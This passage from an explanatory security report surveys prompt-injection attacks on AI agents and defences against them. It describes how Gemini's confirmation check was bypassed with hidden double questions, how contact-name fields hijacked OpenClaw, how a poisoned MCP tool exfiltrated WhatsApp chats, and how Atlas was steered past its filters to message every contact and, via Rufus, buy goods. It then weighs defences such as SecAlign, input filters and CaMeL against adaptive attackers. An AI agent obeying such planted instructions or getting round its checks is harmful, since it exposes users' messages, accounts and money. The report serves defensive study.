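This description of the bug may be accurate, but it is narrow. Meta chose to let people who weren't logged in use the assistant and to let a conversation end in a password reset. It then relied on a check that apparently failed for six weeks before Meta noticed. 404 Media blamed the decision to hand support to an AI chatbot, and Willison advised against connecting a support bot to anything that allows an account takeover in a single step. Android Authority accepts that the surrounding checks were at fault, but points out that automation can repeat one mistake thousands of times.

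Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers can trick AI bots much as they trick human support workers into giving away account access. The comparison is useful, but the published message contained very little persuasion. A support worker might have asked why the email address was new, and even a careless one couldn't have handled thousands of requests without a colleague noticing.

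### What each explanation means for the repair

| Explanation | Main repair | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers tricked the model | Train the assistant to refuse suspicious requests, or filter them | An attacker can write the same message as a real owner |
| A check in the code failed | Compare the email address with the account's records before sending anything | An attacker may control the owner's email; an owner may have lost access to it |
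| The assistant had too much authority | Let it explain the process and collect evidence, but not change login details | Recovery is slower, and attackers can trick staff |

Training the model would have helped least here. A real owner who has changed jobs might send the same few sentences as the hackers did, and the assistant could not tell from the wording who was lying. A stricter assistant would reject some hackers but also some owners, and the hackers could keep rewording the request.

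Ordinary code that compared the email addresses would have stopped the attack as Meta describes it, whatever the model wrote. The code would have looked up the address on the account and sent the link only if the requested address matched.

The comparison with "existing account information" that Meta promised in its letter would work only if an attacker couldn't change that information first. In the Telegram video, the attacker asked the assistant to link a new address before resetting the password. If the assistant could add an address without a check, the attacker's address would become part of the account's records and pass a later comparison. Meta would therefore have to check requests to add an address as well as requests to reset a password.

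A strict match also fails some of the people who most need help. Suppose a photographer opened her account with an email address from a studio she has since left. If she forgets her password, the software will send a reset link to an inbox she can no longer open. The hacked user in the letter from the attorneys general had a worse problem, since the address on the account now belonged to the hacker.

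A recovery system therefore needs a way to accept a new address, and an authorisation check can require other evidence first. For example, the code might accept the photographer's new address only if she is using a phone she has used with the account for years and her selfie video matches her photos. It could then send a warning to the old address and wait three days before making the change. The assistant could explain these steps and collect the video, but the code would decide whether she had met the conditions.

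None of this evidence is perfect. The Instagram attackers used a VPN to appear to be in a familiar location, and a video game character passed Discord's face scan. A warning to the old email address doesn't help if a hacker already controls it. But the waiting period would probably have protected many of the 2026 victims, who still had their old email addresses and could have objected. Meta had said in December that it was improving its text and email alerts about risky activity, but an alert is much less useful if it arrives after the attacker has changed the password.

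The safest option would be to remove the assistant's power to change accounts. Unless Meta hired more people to review requests, though, this would bring back some of the delays it built the assistant to avoid. A reasonable compromise is to let the assistant send a link to an address that has been on the account for a long time and to require more evidence, or a person's approval, for everything else.

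### What Meta did afterwards

On 31 May and in the following days, Meta disabled the recovery tool and cancelled all unused reset links from the faulty route so that attackers couldn't use links they already had. It then put every account that the attackers might have entered behind a mandatory security checkpoint and told the owners to set a new password through a verified channel. The checkpoint was important because disabling the tool didn't lock out attackers who had already entered accounts.

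Meta's notice to users was dated 12 June, although Maine's listing gives 19 June as the notification date. Meta recommended turning on 2FA and watching for phishing messages. It did not offer identity theft protection, according to the Maine listing.

The company also promised to review similar recovery processes across its apps. According to the documents that Isaac and Tan saw, Meta's staff agreed to pause only one experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat", and to leave all other products running. In its letter to Nebraska, Meta described a tool called "High Touch Support", which seems to be the same experiment or to include it. The general support assistant stayed available, so reports that Meta had disabled its AI chatbot were only partly right.

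Leaving the other products on makes sense if Meta's explanation is correct, because a missing check in one route doesn't make every route unsafe. It is harder to justify before the company has finished looking for the same mistake elsewhere. Meta has not published the results of its review.

Meta defended its approach by telling Isaac and Tan that automated support "agents" had increased by 30% the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts the previous year. This appears to be the improvement it announced in December 2025, when the support assistant was still in testing and available only on Facebook. The figure is therefore weak evidence for the benefits of letting the assistant reset Instagram passwords.

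Meta notified regulators in several states, as the law requires, but a breach notice doesn't mean that a regulator is investigating. As of December 2026, no lawsuit or penalty over these takeovers is known, though a small case could easily go unreported. The *Isgur* lawsuit concerns earlier hacks and began before the assistant existed.

It is also unclear whether Meta has relaunched the tool. In September 2026 its product page still advertised help for logged-out users in selected US and Canadian cases, without mentioning the incident. But the wording closely matches the March announcement, so Meta may not have updated the page.

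## Phone and browser assistants that read and send messages

Meta could repair Instagram's recovery assistant because it ran both the assistant and the software behind it. But many people now use phone or browser assistants that work across several companies' apps. An attack can then go through a messaging app that has no AI flaw of its own. The app only has to deliver a stranger's message to a device where an assistant reads it, or keep the user logged in where an assistant can send messages.

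### How an assistant reaches another app's messages

Even an end-to-end encrypted message appears as plain text in a notification or on the screen, where other software with the right permissions can read it.

In November 2026 Reuters reported on complaints inside Meta about Muse, the company's personal agent. According to Shivam's *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy*, Muse had reminded a Meta employee to answer a Signal message from her sister, although she said she had not given it access to other apps. Reuters then ran tests with Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group. On Android, Muse got the text of Signal messages from notifications. On a Mac, it used screenshots and accessibility permissions, which let software operate other apps for people with disabilities. The testers could not reproduce this on an iPhone.

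Meta replied that Muse used only permissions users had explicitly granted, and that some of the reported incidents were hallucinations. The employee and Meta could both be right about permissions, because someone who lets an agent read notifications during setup may not realise this includes private messages from every app.

Nobody attacked the employee. But an agent that can read her sister's message can also read a stranger's, which may contain instructions.

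This kind of access seems fairly common. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* quotes a 2026 Menlo report, which found that 31% of consumers had given agents access to messaging apps and 33% to web browsers. If these figures are self-reported, they would miss anyone who, like the employee, didn't know what an agent could read.

### Notifications that gave Gemini orders

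In *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), Or Yair, a researcher at the security company SafeBreach, explains how a single message could take control of the conversation when Google's Gemini assistant reads notifications on an Android phone.

If a driver asks Gemini to read out new messages, Gemini calls a tool that returns the notifications as text, and a stranger's message enters the context along with everyone else's. The tool reads notifications from WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram, Messenger and SMS, so the message can come through any of them. The attacker doesn't need to get a malicious app onto the phone (The Hacker News, 2026).

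Yair's simplest attacks changed only what Gemini said. For example, Gemini could announce a fake message from the user's manager asking them to put documents in a particular online folder. The attacker didn't need to know the manager's name, because they could instruct Gemini to attribute the message to the first real sender it found in the notifications. Someone looking at the phone could check the original messages, but people often use the voice assistant when they can't look at the screen.

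Getting Gemini to take actions was harder. SafeBreach had previously attacked it through calendar invitations, and Google had strengthened its defences in response. An older technique, which Rehberger had published, was to tell Gemini to wait and act when the user next said something ordinary such as "thanks". Gemini now refused every time Yair tried this, but it would open a connected window if it had just asked the user whether to open it and the user had said yes. Yair inferred that Google's check compared Gemini's last output with the user's reply.

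He therefore made Gemini output two questions at once. The user heard a harmless one, such as whether that was all they needed. The other was a request to open the window, which the user would miss because it was either in a language they didn't understand or not read aloud. When the user answered "yes" to the harmless question, the check treated that as permission to open the window.

With this method, Yair opened a window, made the phone join a Zoom meeting and stream video of the user, and saved a false name in Gemini's long-term memory. He also scheduled a daily task to read the user's recent messages at 8 p.m. The memory belongs to the user's Google account, so a false entry could also affect Gemini on their tablet or smart speaker.

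The Zoom demonstration was partly artificial. Gemini would open only web addresses with a good safety record, so the attack needed a trusted site that redirected the phone to Zoom. For the test, Yair set the phone to connect to his own server when it looked for safebreach.com, and the real site never redirected anyone. He says attackers could easily get a good safety record for their own site, since a harmless site usually gets one automatically after a while.

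Gemini also seemed to refuse web addresses with extra information added at the end, the method PromptArmor used to get an API key out of Slack. The daily task read the user's messages, but SafeBreach did not demonstrate a way to send them to the attacker.

For the attack to work, the attacker had to get a message into the victim's notifications with its text visible. The victim had to ask Gemini to read the notifications and then say yes to the harmless question. Gemini also needed access to something worth controlling, such as a connected window or the Zoom app. These conditions are common enough to make the attack plausible, but SafeBreach gives no success rate.

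SafeBreach reported the problem to Google on 17 August 2025. Google confirmed on 14 November that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks, and SafeBreach published its research on 3 June 2026. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that Google made the change on its own servers and that the researchers found no sign of real attacks.

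Google was in the best position to fix this, because the messaging apps had delivered the messages correctly. WhatsApp and Signal couldn't have filtered the messages on their servers because they were encrypted. But the fix may not last, since Yair had already found a way around Google's previous improvements, and a classifier can miss a new version of an attack. He argues that the deeper problem is having one LLM receive both the user's conversation and the instructions that control its tools.

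### Contact cards that OpenClaw read as requests

OpenClaw is a personal agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes requests through apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in late 2025, and it quickly gained more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to HiddenLayer. Stars show interest but don't measure how many people use a program.

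People can send OpenClaw more than plain text. For example, a user might forward a plumber's contact card and ask the agent to look up the business. The card is a message object, which has separate fields for details such as name and phone number. OpenClaw turned some of these fields into text and put them directly into the LLM's prompt.

*Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects*, by the security company Imperva, describes how an attacker could put instructions in contact names and location labels. OpenClaw marked text from web pages as untrusted but did not mark these fields. A contact name could also contain the symbols that OpenClaw used to mark the end of the contact details, so the LLM could read the rest of the name as part of the user's own message.

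The user was unlikely to see the instruction, because the app displayed only the beginning of a long name. In its test, Imperva worded the instruction as the user's own request to install a program. OpenClaw downloaded and ran the program, which only created an empty file to prove that the attack had worked. A real attacker could have used the same method to read files or control the computer, unless the owner had restricted what OpenClaw could do.

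Imperva got the same result with an ordinary contact, a vCard (a contact file) and a shared location, but an instruction hidden in an image failed. The researchers think the difference arises because companies have trained their models against the well-known image attack but not against unusual message objects. That may be part of the reason, but the image also lacked the formatting trick that made the contact name look like the user's words. Imperva tested one Gemini model and doesn't report how often each method succeeded.

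OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.4.23 by moving the fields into a separate part of the input marked as untrusted. Users run OpenClaw themselves, so they have to install the update. The marking should help, but no label in the context can guarantee that the model will ignore injected instructions. WhatsApp could make the attack easier to notice by showing suspiciously long names in full.

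This was a laboratory demonstration, and Imperva doesn't report any real victims. Imperva saw similar weaknesses in other assistants but doesn't name them. There is no common standard for how an agent should pass contacts and locations to an LLM, so each developer could make the same mistake.

The update also doesn't protect OpenClaw against every attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Varonis found a separate phishing weakness that no patch can remove. The practical defence is to limit what the agent can do without its owner.

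### The WhatsApp connector attack of 2025

An agent can also get WhatsApp access through a connector, which gives it tools for reading and sending messages. Willison wrote about an attack on one of these connectors that Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer originally reported in Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (7 April 2025). They tested a connector called whatsapp-mcp with Cursor, a programming app that has an AI agent. The connector used MCP, the same standard as Anthropic's Slack connector.

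In the first experiment, the user had installed a second connector, which the attacker controlled. It appeared to offer a tool that returned a random fact each day. Agents learn what an MCP tool does from its description, and the attacker's connector replaced its harmless description after the user had approved it. The new description contained instructions to redirect any WhatsApp message to the attacker's number and add the user's recent chats.

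The attack only required the agent to read the random-fact tool's description, not to use the tool. Invariant Labs had warned about this kind of attack a few days earlier in *MCP Security Notification* (2025), calling it "tool poisoning". Isolating the malicious connector from the rest of the computer would not have helped, since the agent itself read the private chats and sent them through WhatsApp.

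Cursor asked the user to approve the message before it went out, but the approval window was misleading. It identified the recipient by phone number, which many people wouldn't recognise as wrong. The message appeared to contain only a short greeting because the stolen chats were far off to the right and no scroll bar was visible.

Two days later Invariant Labs added a second experiment that did not need a malicious connector. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the agent read the message when listing recent chats. The researchers had to make the message imitate the end of a chat record, so that the text that followed seemed to come from outside the message. The technique resembles SQL injection and the specially formatted contact name that worked against OpenClaw.

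The second attack was harder and obtained less, leaking phone numbers from the user's contacts, while the first could leak chats. Invariant Labs suggests that models may give tool results less weight than tool descriptions. It also says that the first attack could take only messages already in the agent's context, which could include the user's entire chat history.

Both experiments were demonstrations, and neither exposed a flaw in WhatsApp's encryption. WhatsApp's servers would have received what looked like a normal message from the user's account. Cursor's developers could have shown the full message and asked for approval again when a tool description changed. The connector's developer could have limited which numbers the agent could message. Invariant Labs doesn't report that either made these changes. It was promoting its own security products for AI agents, so it had a commercial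 reason to publicise the danger. However, it published enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

### How a newsletter request reached every WhatsApp contact

A browser assistant can read and send WhatsApp messages without a connector if the user is already logged in to WhatsApp Web. The browser's same-origin policy normally stops a script on one site from reading or controlling another, but it doesn't restrict an AI agent that operates the browser, because the agent can work in every tab as the user.

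OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with such an agent, in October 2025. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* describes an attack on it that the security company Zenity presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. The researchers planted a comment under a post on X. When a user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter from the thread, the comment directed the agent to the researchers' page, which presented tasks in WhatsApp as sign-up steps. Atlas then opened WhatsApp Web, read the contact list, and sent every contact a phishing message from the user's account.

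Zenity calls this "intent collision" because the agent combines the user's request with the attacker's instructions into one plan. The user had asked only for a newsletter, but the page made messaging the contacts seem necessary to get it.

Atlas had filters for suspicious pages, injected instructions and actions on sensitive sites. The researchers got past them with a convincing page, instructions in a form the filters handled poorly, and a false claim that the WhatsApp account was only for testing. Atlas recognised WhatsApp as a sensitive site and displayed a red warning throughout, but still sent the messages.

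The message asked each recipient to sign up for the newsletter too, according to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*. The Indian Express calls the attack worm-like because a recipient's browser could repeat the process with that person's contacts. For the attack to spread this way, the recipient would have to be logged in to WhatsApp Web, use a vulnerable AI browser, and ask it to sign up.

If every victim had 200 contacts and one in 100 met all these conditions, each victim would lead to two more and the attack would keep growing. At one in 400, each victim would lead to only half a victim on average, and the attack would soon die out. The Indian Express reports that AI browsers have attracted fewer users than the industry hoped, which makes the lower rate more likely for now. Even without AI, a message from a friend could still lead people to an ordinary phishing site.

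Zenity demonstrated one account messaging its contacts but did not show the attack spreading from them to others, and no real attack of this kind is known. WhatsApp could perhaps limit how quickly one account sends identical messages, but it would be hard to tell the agent from the account's owner. OpenAI was better placed to act because it controlled what Atlas could do on other sites.

In a related test, the researchers got Atlas to put a tablet in an Amazon shopping cart and change the delivery address to their own. But Atlas would not press the final purchase button, and after trying for a couple of days, they concluded that OpenAI had blocked that step in ordinary code. They then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did.

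Rufus treated a request from the customer's account as proof of what the customer wanted, which is much the same mistake Bankr made with Grok's posts. OpenAI's block covered a purchase button, but Amazon offered another way to buy. Amazon could fix this by requiring the customer to approve the order somewhere a browser agent can't reach, such as on their phone.

Zenity reported both attacks to OpenAI on 11 January 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the report on 17 February. Zenity says there is no patch because the problem comes from the basic design of an AI browser. But OpenAI told WIRED that it had deployed an update earlier in the year to address the issue, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Browser Flaw Could Let Hackers Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts*.

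The update may have stopped this particular attack without removing the underlying weakness. OpenAI had said in December 2025 that some attack methods against AI browsers were likely to persist (Nolan, 2025). There is no known independent test of the update. OpenAI also scheduled Atlas to close on 9 August 2026, but said it had carried the new protections over to the browser features in the ChatGPT app. Closing Atlas therefore doesn't settle whether the attack could work on those features.

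The same research found more than 20 flaws in AI browsers and extensions from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. Zenity considered Atlas the best protected of the products it tested. In another demonstration, a malicious email led Anthropic's Claude in Chrome extension to compromise several accounts, including one on Slack, according to CTech.

### Why asking the user often failed

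Asking the user before sending a message or opening a window can help prevent attacks, since the user knows what they want. This defence depends on the request being accurate and the answer really coming from the user.

| Demonstration | What the user saw or heard | What a better request would do |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini notifications | A harmless question | Name the window and ask specifically whether to open it |
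| WhatsApp connector | An unfamiliar number and a short greeting | Show the whole message and warn that the number is not a contact |
| Atlas and WhatsApp | No effective request, because planted text had already claimed that the user agreed | Give the number of recipients and wait for a click that the agent cannot make |

Atlas's instruction to ask before sending messages was in its system prompt, so the researchers could override it with a false claim that the user had already agreed. Gemini had a stronger check, but the attacker could influence the question the check relied on. In both cases, ordinary code could write the confirmation request from the details of the tool call, such as the device or the recipients, and refuse to continue without a separate answer from the user.

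Code alone can't protect users if the design hides important information. The connector's approval window showed the real message only to users who scrolled sideways. A long list of recipients or a web address full of private data could be hidden in the same way.

People may also approve requests without reading them, especially if an agent asks many times a day. It would be better to let the agent do harmless things freely and ask for confirmation only before actions such as messaging someone new. Notebookcheck reports that Zenity also defeated the mode in which Claude asks for permission, and passes on advice not to rely on that mode. Zenity's researchers recommend not logging in to important accounts with an AI browser. This protects the accounts even if confirmation fails, but removes much of the convenience that leads people to use these browsers.

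A warning is much less useful after the action. TechRadar describes a test in which the security company Salt Labs sent an email containing disguised code to Manus, an agent connected to a Gmail account. Manus warned its owner about the malicious code only after running it. The flaw has since been patched.

### Real messages aimed at assistants

The best evidence that criminals are trying similar attacks comes from email. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign that hid instructions for AI assistants in its emails, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*. Each email had a password-protected attachment to deceive the reader. If the reader ignored it, the hidden text could still make an assistant's summary describe the email as genuine or urgent.

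Barracuda also found an invoice email with hidden instructions for an assistant to add a false urgent task to its summary, asking the reader to change a supplier's payment details. This resembles the false bank account in the tenants' chat. Barracuda did not say how widespread the phishing campaign was, and Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report any confirmed losses. The emails are good evidence that attackers are trying to influence assistants, but they don't show how often the attempts succeed or whether the same people are sending instructions through messaging apps.

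### What a messaging app can block

On 20 November 2026, two days after the Reuters report about Muse, Signal announced that it would block screenshots on phones by default to keep AI agents from reading chats. The Korea Times' *Signal restricts screenshots to block AI agents from reading messages* (2026) reports that users can turn the block off through a pop-up that appears when Signal detects an attempt to read the screen. Klosowski (2026), in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, welcomed the change as a useful barrier because Apple and Google had added operating system AI features that can read the contents of apps.

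Signal's main concern was privacy, but the block can also reduce prompt injection, because an assistant can't follow instructions in a message it never receives. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, called the protections incomplete. Signal can't reliably block screenshots on a Mac, although Apple closed the route Muse had used. Signal has asked Apple, Google and Microsoft for better ways to keep agents out and for more information about what their agents read.

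The screenshot block also leaves notifications exposed, which is how Muse read Signal messages on Android and how Yair's instructions reached Gemini. GSMinfo's *ШІ-агент Meta прочитав листування в Signal, до якого не мав доступу* explains that users can set Signal to hide the sender and text in notifications. An assistant that reads the notification then learns only that a message has arrived, but the user also has to open Signal to see who sent it and what it says.

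## What platforms changed, and how well the defences hold

Signal tries to keep messages away from AI assistants. Companies whose own AI features summarise or answer messages can't do that, because those features have to read what strangers write. After the earlier attacks, Google improved a classifier to catch malicious notifications, and Slack patched its AI search without explaining how. Meta repaired the check on email addresses in Instagram's recovery system, and Bankr now lists default spending limits.

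Google's classifier is meant to stop injected instructions from affecting the model. Meta's check and Bankr's limits work even if the model follows those instructions. The difference matters because researchers have broken most of the defences they tested that try to stop injected instructions from working on the model.

### Marking untrusted text

The defences that are easiest to add change only the prompt. In spotlighting, the software marks untrusted text, for example with special symbols, and tells the model not to follow instructions inside the marks. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. In the tenants' chat, the model would receive the question about the boiler, then the stranger's note, then the question again.

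These methods can defeat crude injections. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that ran 41,824 attacks on 19 LLMs, found that strengthening the models' instructions was the most effective single defence tested, although its effect on their ordinary work varied. More capable models weren't necessarily safer, and models rarely refused an injected instruction explicitly.

But the marks and the repeated question are only more tokens in the same context, like the warning that failed to protect GPT-3 in 2022, and an attacker can write an instruction that accounts for them. For example, a planted message can present the attacker's task as a step the assistant must complete before it can do what the user asked. Repeating the user's request doesn't help much against this, because the model treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

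### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

Companies can also train a model to treat instructions differently depending on where they appear. In one training example, the user might ask for a summary of a restaurant review that contains an instruction to write a poem, and the correct answer is the summary.

StruQ, a research system, trains a model on many examples like this. SecAlign, a later one, instead teaches the model to prefer the answer that follows the trusted request over the answer that follows the planted one. Both systems put reserved tokens between the instructions and the data, and a filter removes those tokens from incoming text so that a stranger can't fake the boundary. OpenAI's "instruction hierarchy" training works on the same principle, according to Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*

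Google trains Gemini in a similar way. SecurityWeek reports that an automated system generates injections against Gemini 2.5, and that Google then trains the model to ignore the successful ones and carry out the user's original request.

Pandya and colleagues tested StruQ and SecAlign by adding a short string of tokens to the injected instruction. A vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens allows around 10<sup>125</sup> strings of 25 tokens, so an attacker can't try them all. An older method called GCG changes one token at a time and keeps the changes that make the attacker's desired output more likely. It succeeded against StruQ about 60% of the time but almost never against SecAlign.

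The researchers' new method searched for strings that drew the model's attention to the injected instruction and away from everything else. Attention is the part of the calculation that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. With up to 25 added tokens, the attack succeeded 75% of the time against a SecAlign version of Mistral and 57% against a version of Llama 3. Longer strings raised the success rate to as much as 80%.

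This was a white-box test, so the attackers had the model's internal numbers. They also knew the full context. Pandya and colleagues admit that this is often unrealistic. Someone posting a comment on X, for example, doesn't know what else will be in Grok's context. The results show that training did not create a firm boundary between instructions and data, but they don't show how often an ordinary scammer would succeed.

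### Filters

An input filter is a classifier that checks text before it reaches the LLM and blocks or removes anything that looks like an injection. Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor are examples. An output filter checks what the model produced, such as a link, before the app displays it or acts on it.

Developers can add a filter without changing the LLM, but the filter often lacks the information it needs. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email looks like routine office correspondence about a restructuring, but one of the tasks it lists is for the reader's AI assistant to find an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". The attack worked half the time with one specific user request.

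A filter can't easily verify whether the company has such a system. OpenAI compares the problem to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and says filters don't usually catch such well-developed attacks.

A stricter filter also blocks more harmless text. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how many ordinary tasks an assistant could complete when nobody was attacking it. Two input filters, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector, reduced that number by between a quarter and a half on every model tested. In the tenants' chat, such a filter might remove a plumber's request for a meter reading because it looks like an instruction, and the member would never hear about the request.

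### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known injections. A defence can do well by recognising those particular wordings, but a real attacker can choose different ones.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with methods adapted to each one. Their automated attacks all generated some wordings, scored the results and used the best to produce new ones. One method used the model's internal calculations, one trained an LLM to write better attacks, and one had an LLM repeatedly rewrite the most successful attempts. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

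The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the papers that introduced them had reported attack success rates near zero. On a selected group of test cases, the automated rewriting method succeeded in 69%, while at least one human participant succeeded in every case.

The MELON defence runs the model twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise the retrieved text. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the text, so MELON blocks it. The rewriting attack succeeded 76% of the time even when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked. An attacker who knew the design could write the planted text so that the model would ignore the harmful instruction when it was only writing a summary. The tool calls in the two runs then differed, so MELON didn't block the harmful one, and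 the success rate rose to 95%.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much effort it would take, so they gave attackers plenty of help. They didn't restrict computing power, and they let the attack on the filters use each filter's confidence score.

Ma and colleagues tested a much more limited attacker. It didn't know which defence was running and could see only when an injection succeeded, as a real thief would when stolen money arrived in an account. Gemini 3.1 Pro examined the best attempts so far, suggested why they had worked, and wrote a new one. It had only six rounds for each target, and the same injection had to work on several different user requests.

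The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. The fixed-attack figures for PIGuard, Protect AI and DRIFT come from Ma and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Method | Fixed attacks | Adapting attacker, Ma and colleagues | Adapting attacker, Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | As low as 1% (Nasr and colleagues) | – | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | 2% (as its developers reported) | – | 96% |
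| PIGuard | Filters input | 0% | 28% | 71% |
| Protect AI | Filters input | 7.2% | 15.4% | Over 90% |
| DRIFT | Restricts actions to a plan | 2.6% | 6.4% | – |

The last two columns aren't directly comparable because the models and the attackers' knowledge differed. But PIGuard, which had stopped every fixed attack, failed in both.

The choice of model also had a large effect. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adapting attack got past PIGuard only 4.6% of the time. With no defence, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the fixed attack in 0.3% of cases, so any filter added to it would have appeared to work. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so its figures probably overstate the risk for the best current models.

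In a messaging app, an attacker can often practise in private. Someone who wants to attack Slack AI can set up a workspace, post injections and ask the questions a victim might ask. Grok's replies are public, so an attacker on X can see what worked. A company might notice hundreds of strange requests from one account, but is less likely to notice them if they are spread across many accounts.

Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as one part of a defence because filters stop careless attackers. This is reasonable, since most injections found on the open web were pranks or attempts to deter scrapers, and few looked like they were written by someone who had studied a particular filter.

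### What it means to stop 99% of attempts

Suppose a filter stops 99% of injection attempts, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the chances of any other. The probability that the filter stops all of *n* attempts is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, so the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. This is about 50% for 69 attempts and 95% for 300. An attacker can easily make 300 attempts on a social app, where posting costs almost nothing.

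The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts usually aren't. If an attacker reposts a blocked sentence 300 times and the filter always gives it the same score, all 300 attempts will fail. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than calculated, while one whose account the platform suspends after ten attempts will do worse.

Dependence on the filter can also make a single bypass much more harmful, because a wording that gets through may keep working on thousands of users until the company notices. The attack still fails unless the model follows the instruction and has some way to cause harm.

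### Limiting data and tools

Meta calls prompt injection a fundamental, unsolved weakness of all LLMs. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore recommends limiting what an agent can do. An agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

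Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the user's inbox to the attacker. The attack works only if the assistant has all three properties, so a developer can stop it by removing any one. The assistant could be restricted to reading messages from trusted senders, working without access to the real inbox, or sending email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. If an agent needs all three, Meta says it shouldn't act without supervision by a person or another reliable check.

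WhatsApp's message summaries roughly follow Meta's rule, since they read strangers' messages and private chats but have no tool for sending anything. Instagram's recovery assistant seems to have had all three properties, because it took requests from people who weren't logged in and could give them access to private accounts. The email address check should have provided the reliable validation that the rule requires, but it failed.

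Meta acknowledges that the rule has limits. A user may approve a harmful action without checking it, and an agent with only two of the properties can still give a false answer. The summary with the wrong bank details would satisfy the rule but could cost a tenant a lot of money.

OpenAI similarly reasons that an attacker needs both a way to influence the system and a capability that is dangerous when misused, so it tries to control those capabilities. It compares an AI agent to a human support worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the worker's employer uses ordinary software to limit refunds instead of relying on the worker to recognise every lie.

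When an AI agent fetches a web address, the address can carry private data to an attacker. A list of trusted sites doesn't fully solve this, because a trusted site may redirect the request elsewhere, and frequent warnings about other sites can train people to click through them. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a stricter safeguard called Safe Url, which lets the agent fetch an address automatically only if that exact address is in an index of public web addresses. The index is kept by an independent crawler that has no access to anyone's conversations. An address containing a user's API key almost certainly wouldn't be in it. The agent would then have to find another source, or the user would see the information to be sent and decide whether to go ahead.

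This is a strong defence against leaks of the kind PromptArmor demonstrated in Slack, because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. An attacker could in principle still extract a secret slowly by publishing a page for each letter of the alphabet, waiting for the crawler to index them, and getting the agent to fetch them in an order that spells out the secret. OpenAI also points out that the test doesn't show whether a page is truthful or free of injected instructions.

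Users who want more protection can switch off the risky features. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a setting that limits browsing to saved copies of pages and turns off features such as Agent Mode, Deep Research and file downloads. Ordinary software enforces these restrictions, so an injection can't lift them by manipulating the model. OpenAI introduced the setting for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI says most people don't need it. Many probably wouldn't accept losing so many useful features.

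### Authorisation outside the model

An authorisation check doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it has to check the right conditions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that pays invoices and tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse, so that it can keep processing them. The supplier is approved and the price is within the limit, so a check of only those two conditions would allow the payment, even though the company asked the agent to pay invoices, not to sign a new contract.

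OpenAI therefore recommends that the software check whether an action is part of the task the agent received, and require separate approval if it isn't. It also says untrusted content must not be able to authorise a sensitive action. If a stranger writes that the user has already agreed to something, as in the attack on Atlas, the software should ignore the claim and look for a record of the user's consent.

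Such checks can limit only the actions they cover. OpenAI warns that an agent that needs approval to send a message still has access to sensitive records, which might leak by another permitted route. A developer therefore has to find every route, including less obvious ones such as link previews.

### Separating the model that reads from the one that acts

Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL in 2025 to make many injections fail by design. Suppose a member of the tenants' association asks an assistant to find the plumber's phone number in the group chat and send it to her sister. One LLM receives only her request and writes a short program with those two steps. A second LLM, which has no tools, reads the chat and returns the phone number. Ordinary code runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from.

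If a stranger's note tells the assistant to send the member's address to someone else, nothing happens, because the LLM that wrote the program never received the note and the LLM that read it can't send anything. The code can also refuse to send private data to a recipient whose details came from an untrusted message. The stranger could still post a false phone number for the plumber, and the assistant might send that to the sister.

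Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL alongside other designs that restrict an agent's actions. They judged it the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced ordinary usefulness the most on four of the five models. DRIFT, which checks actions against a plan based on the user's request, reduced the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent, which restricts the tools an agent can use, and ROPE, which tracks the origin of important values, reduced task completion by no more than 7 percentage points. ROPE's result deserves some caution because several of the researchers who tested it also developed it.

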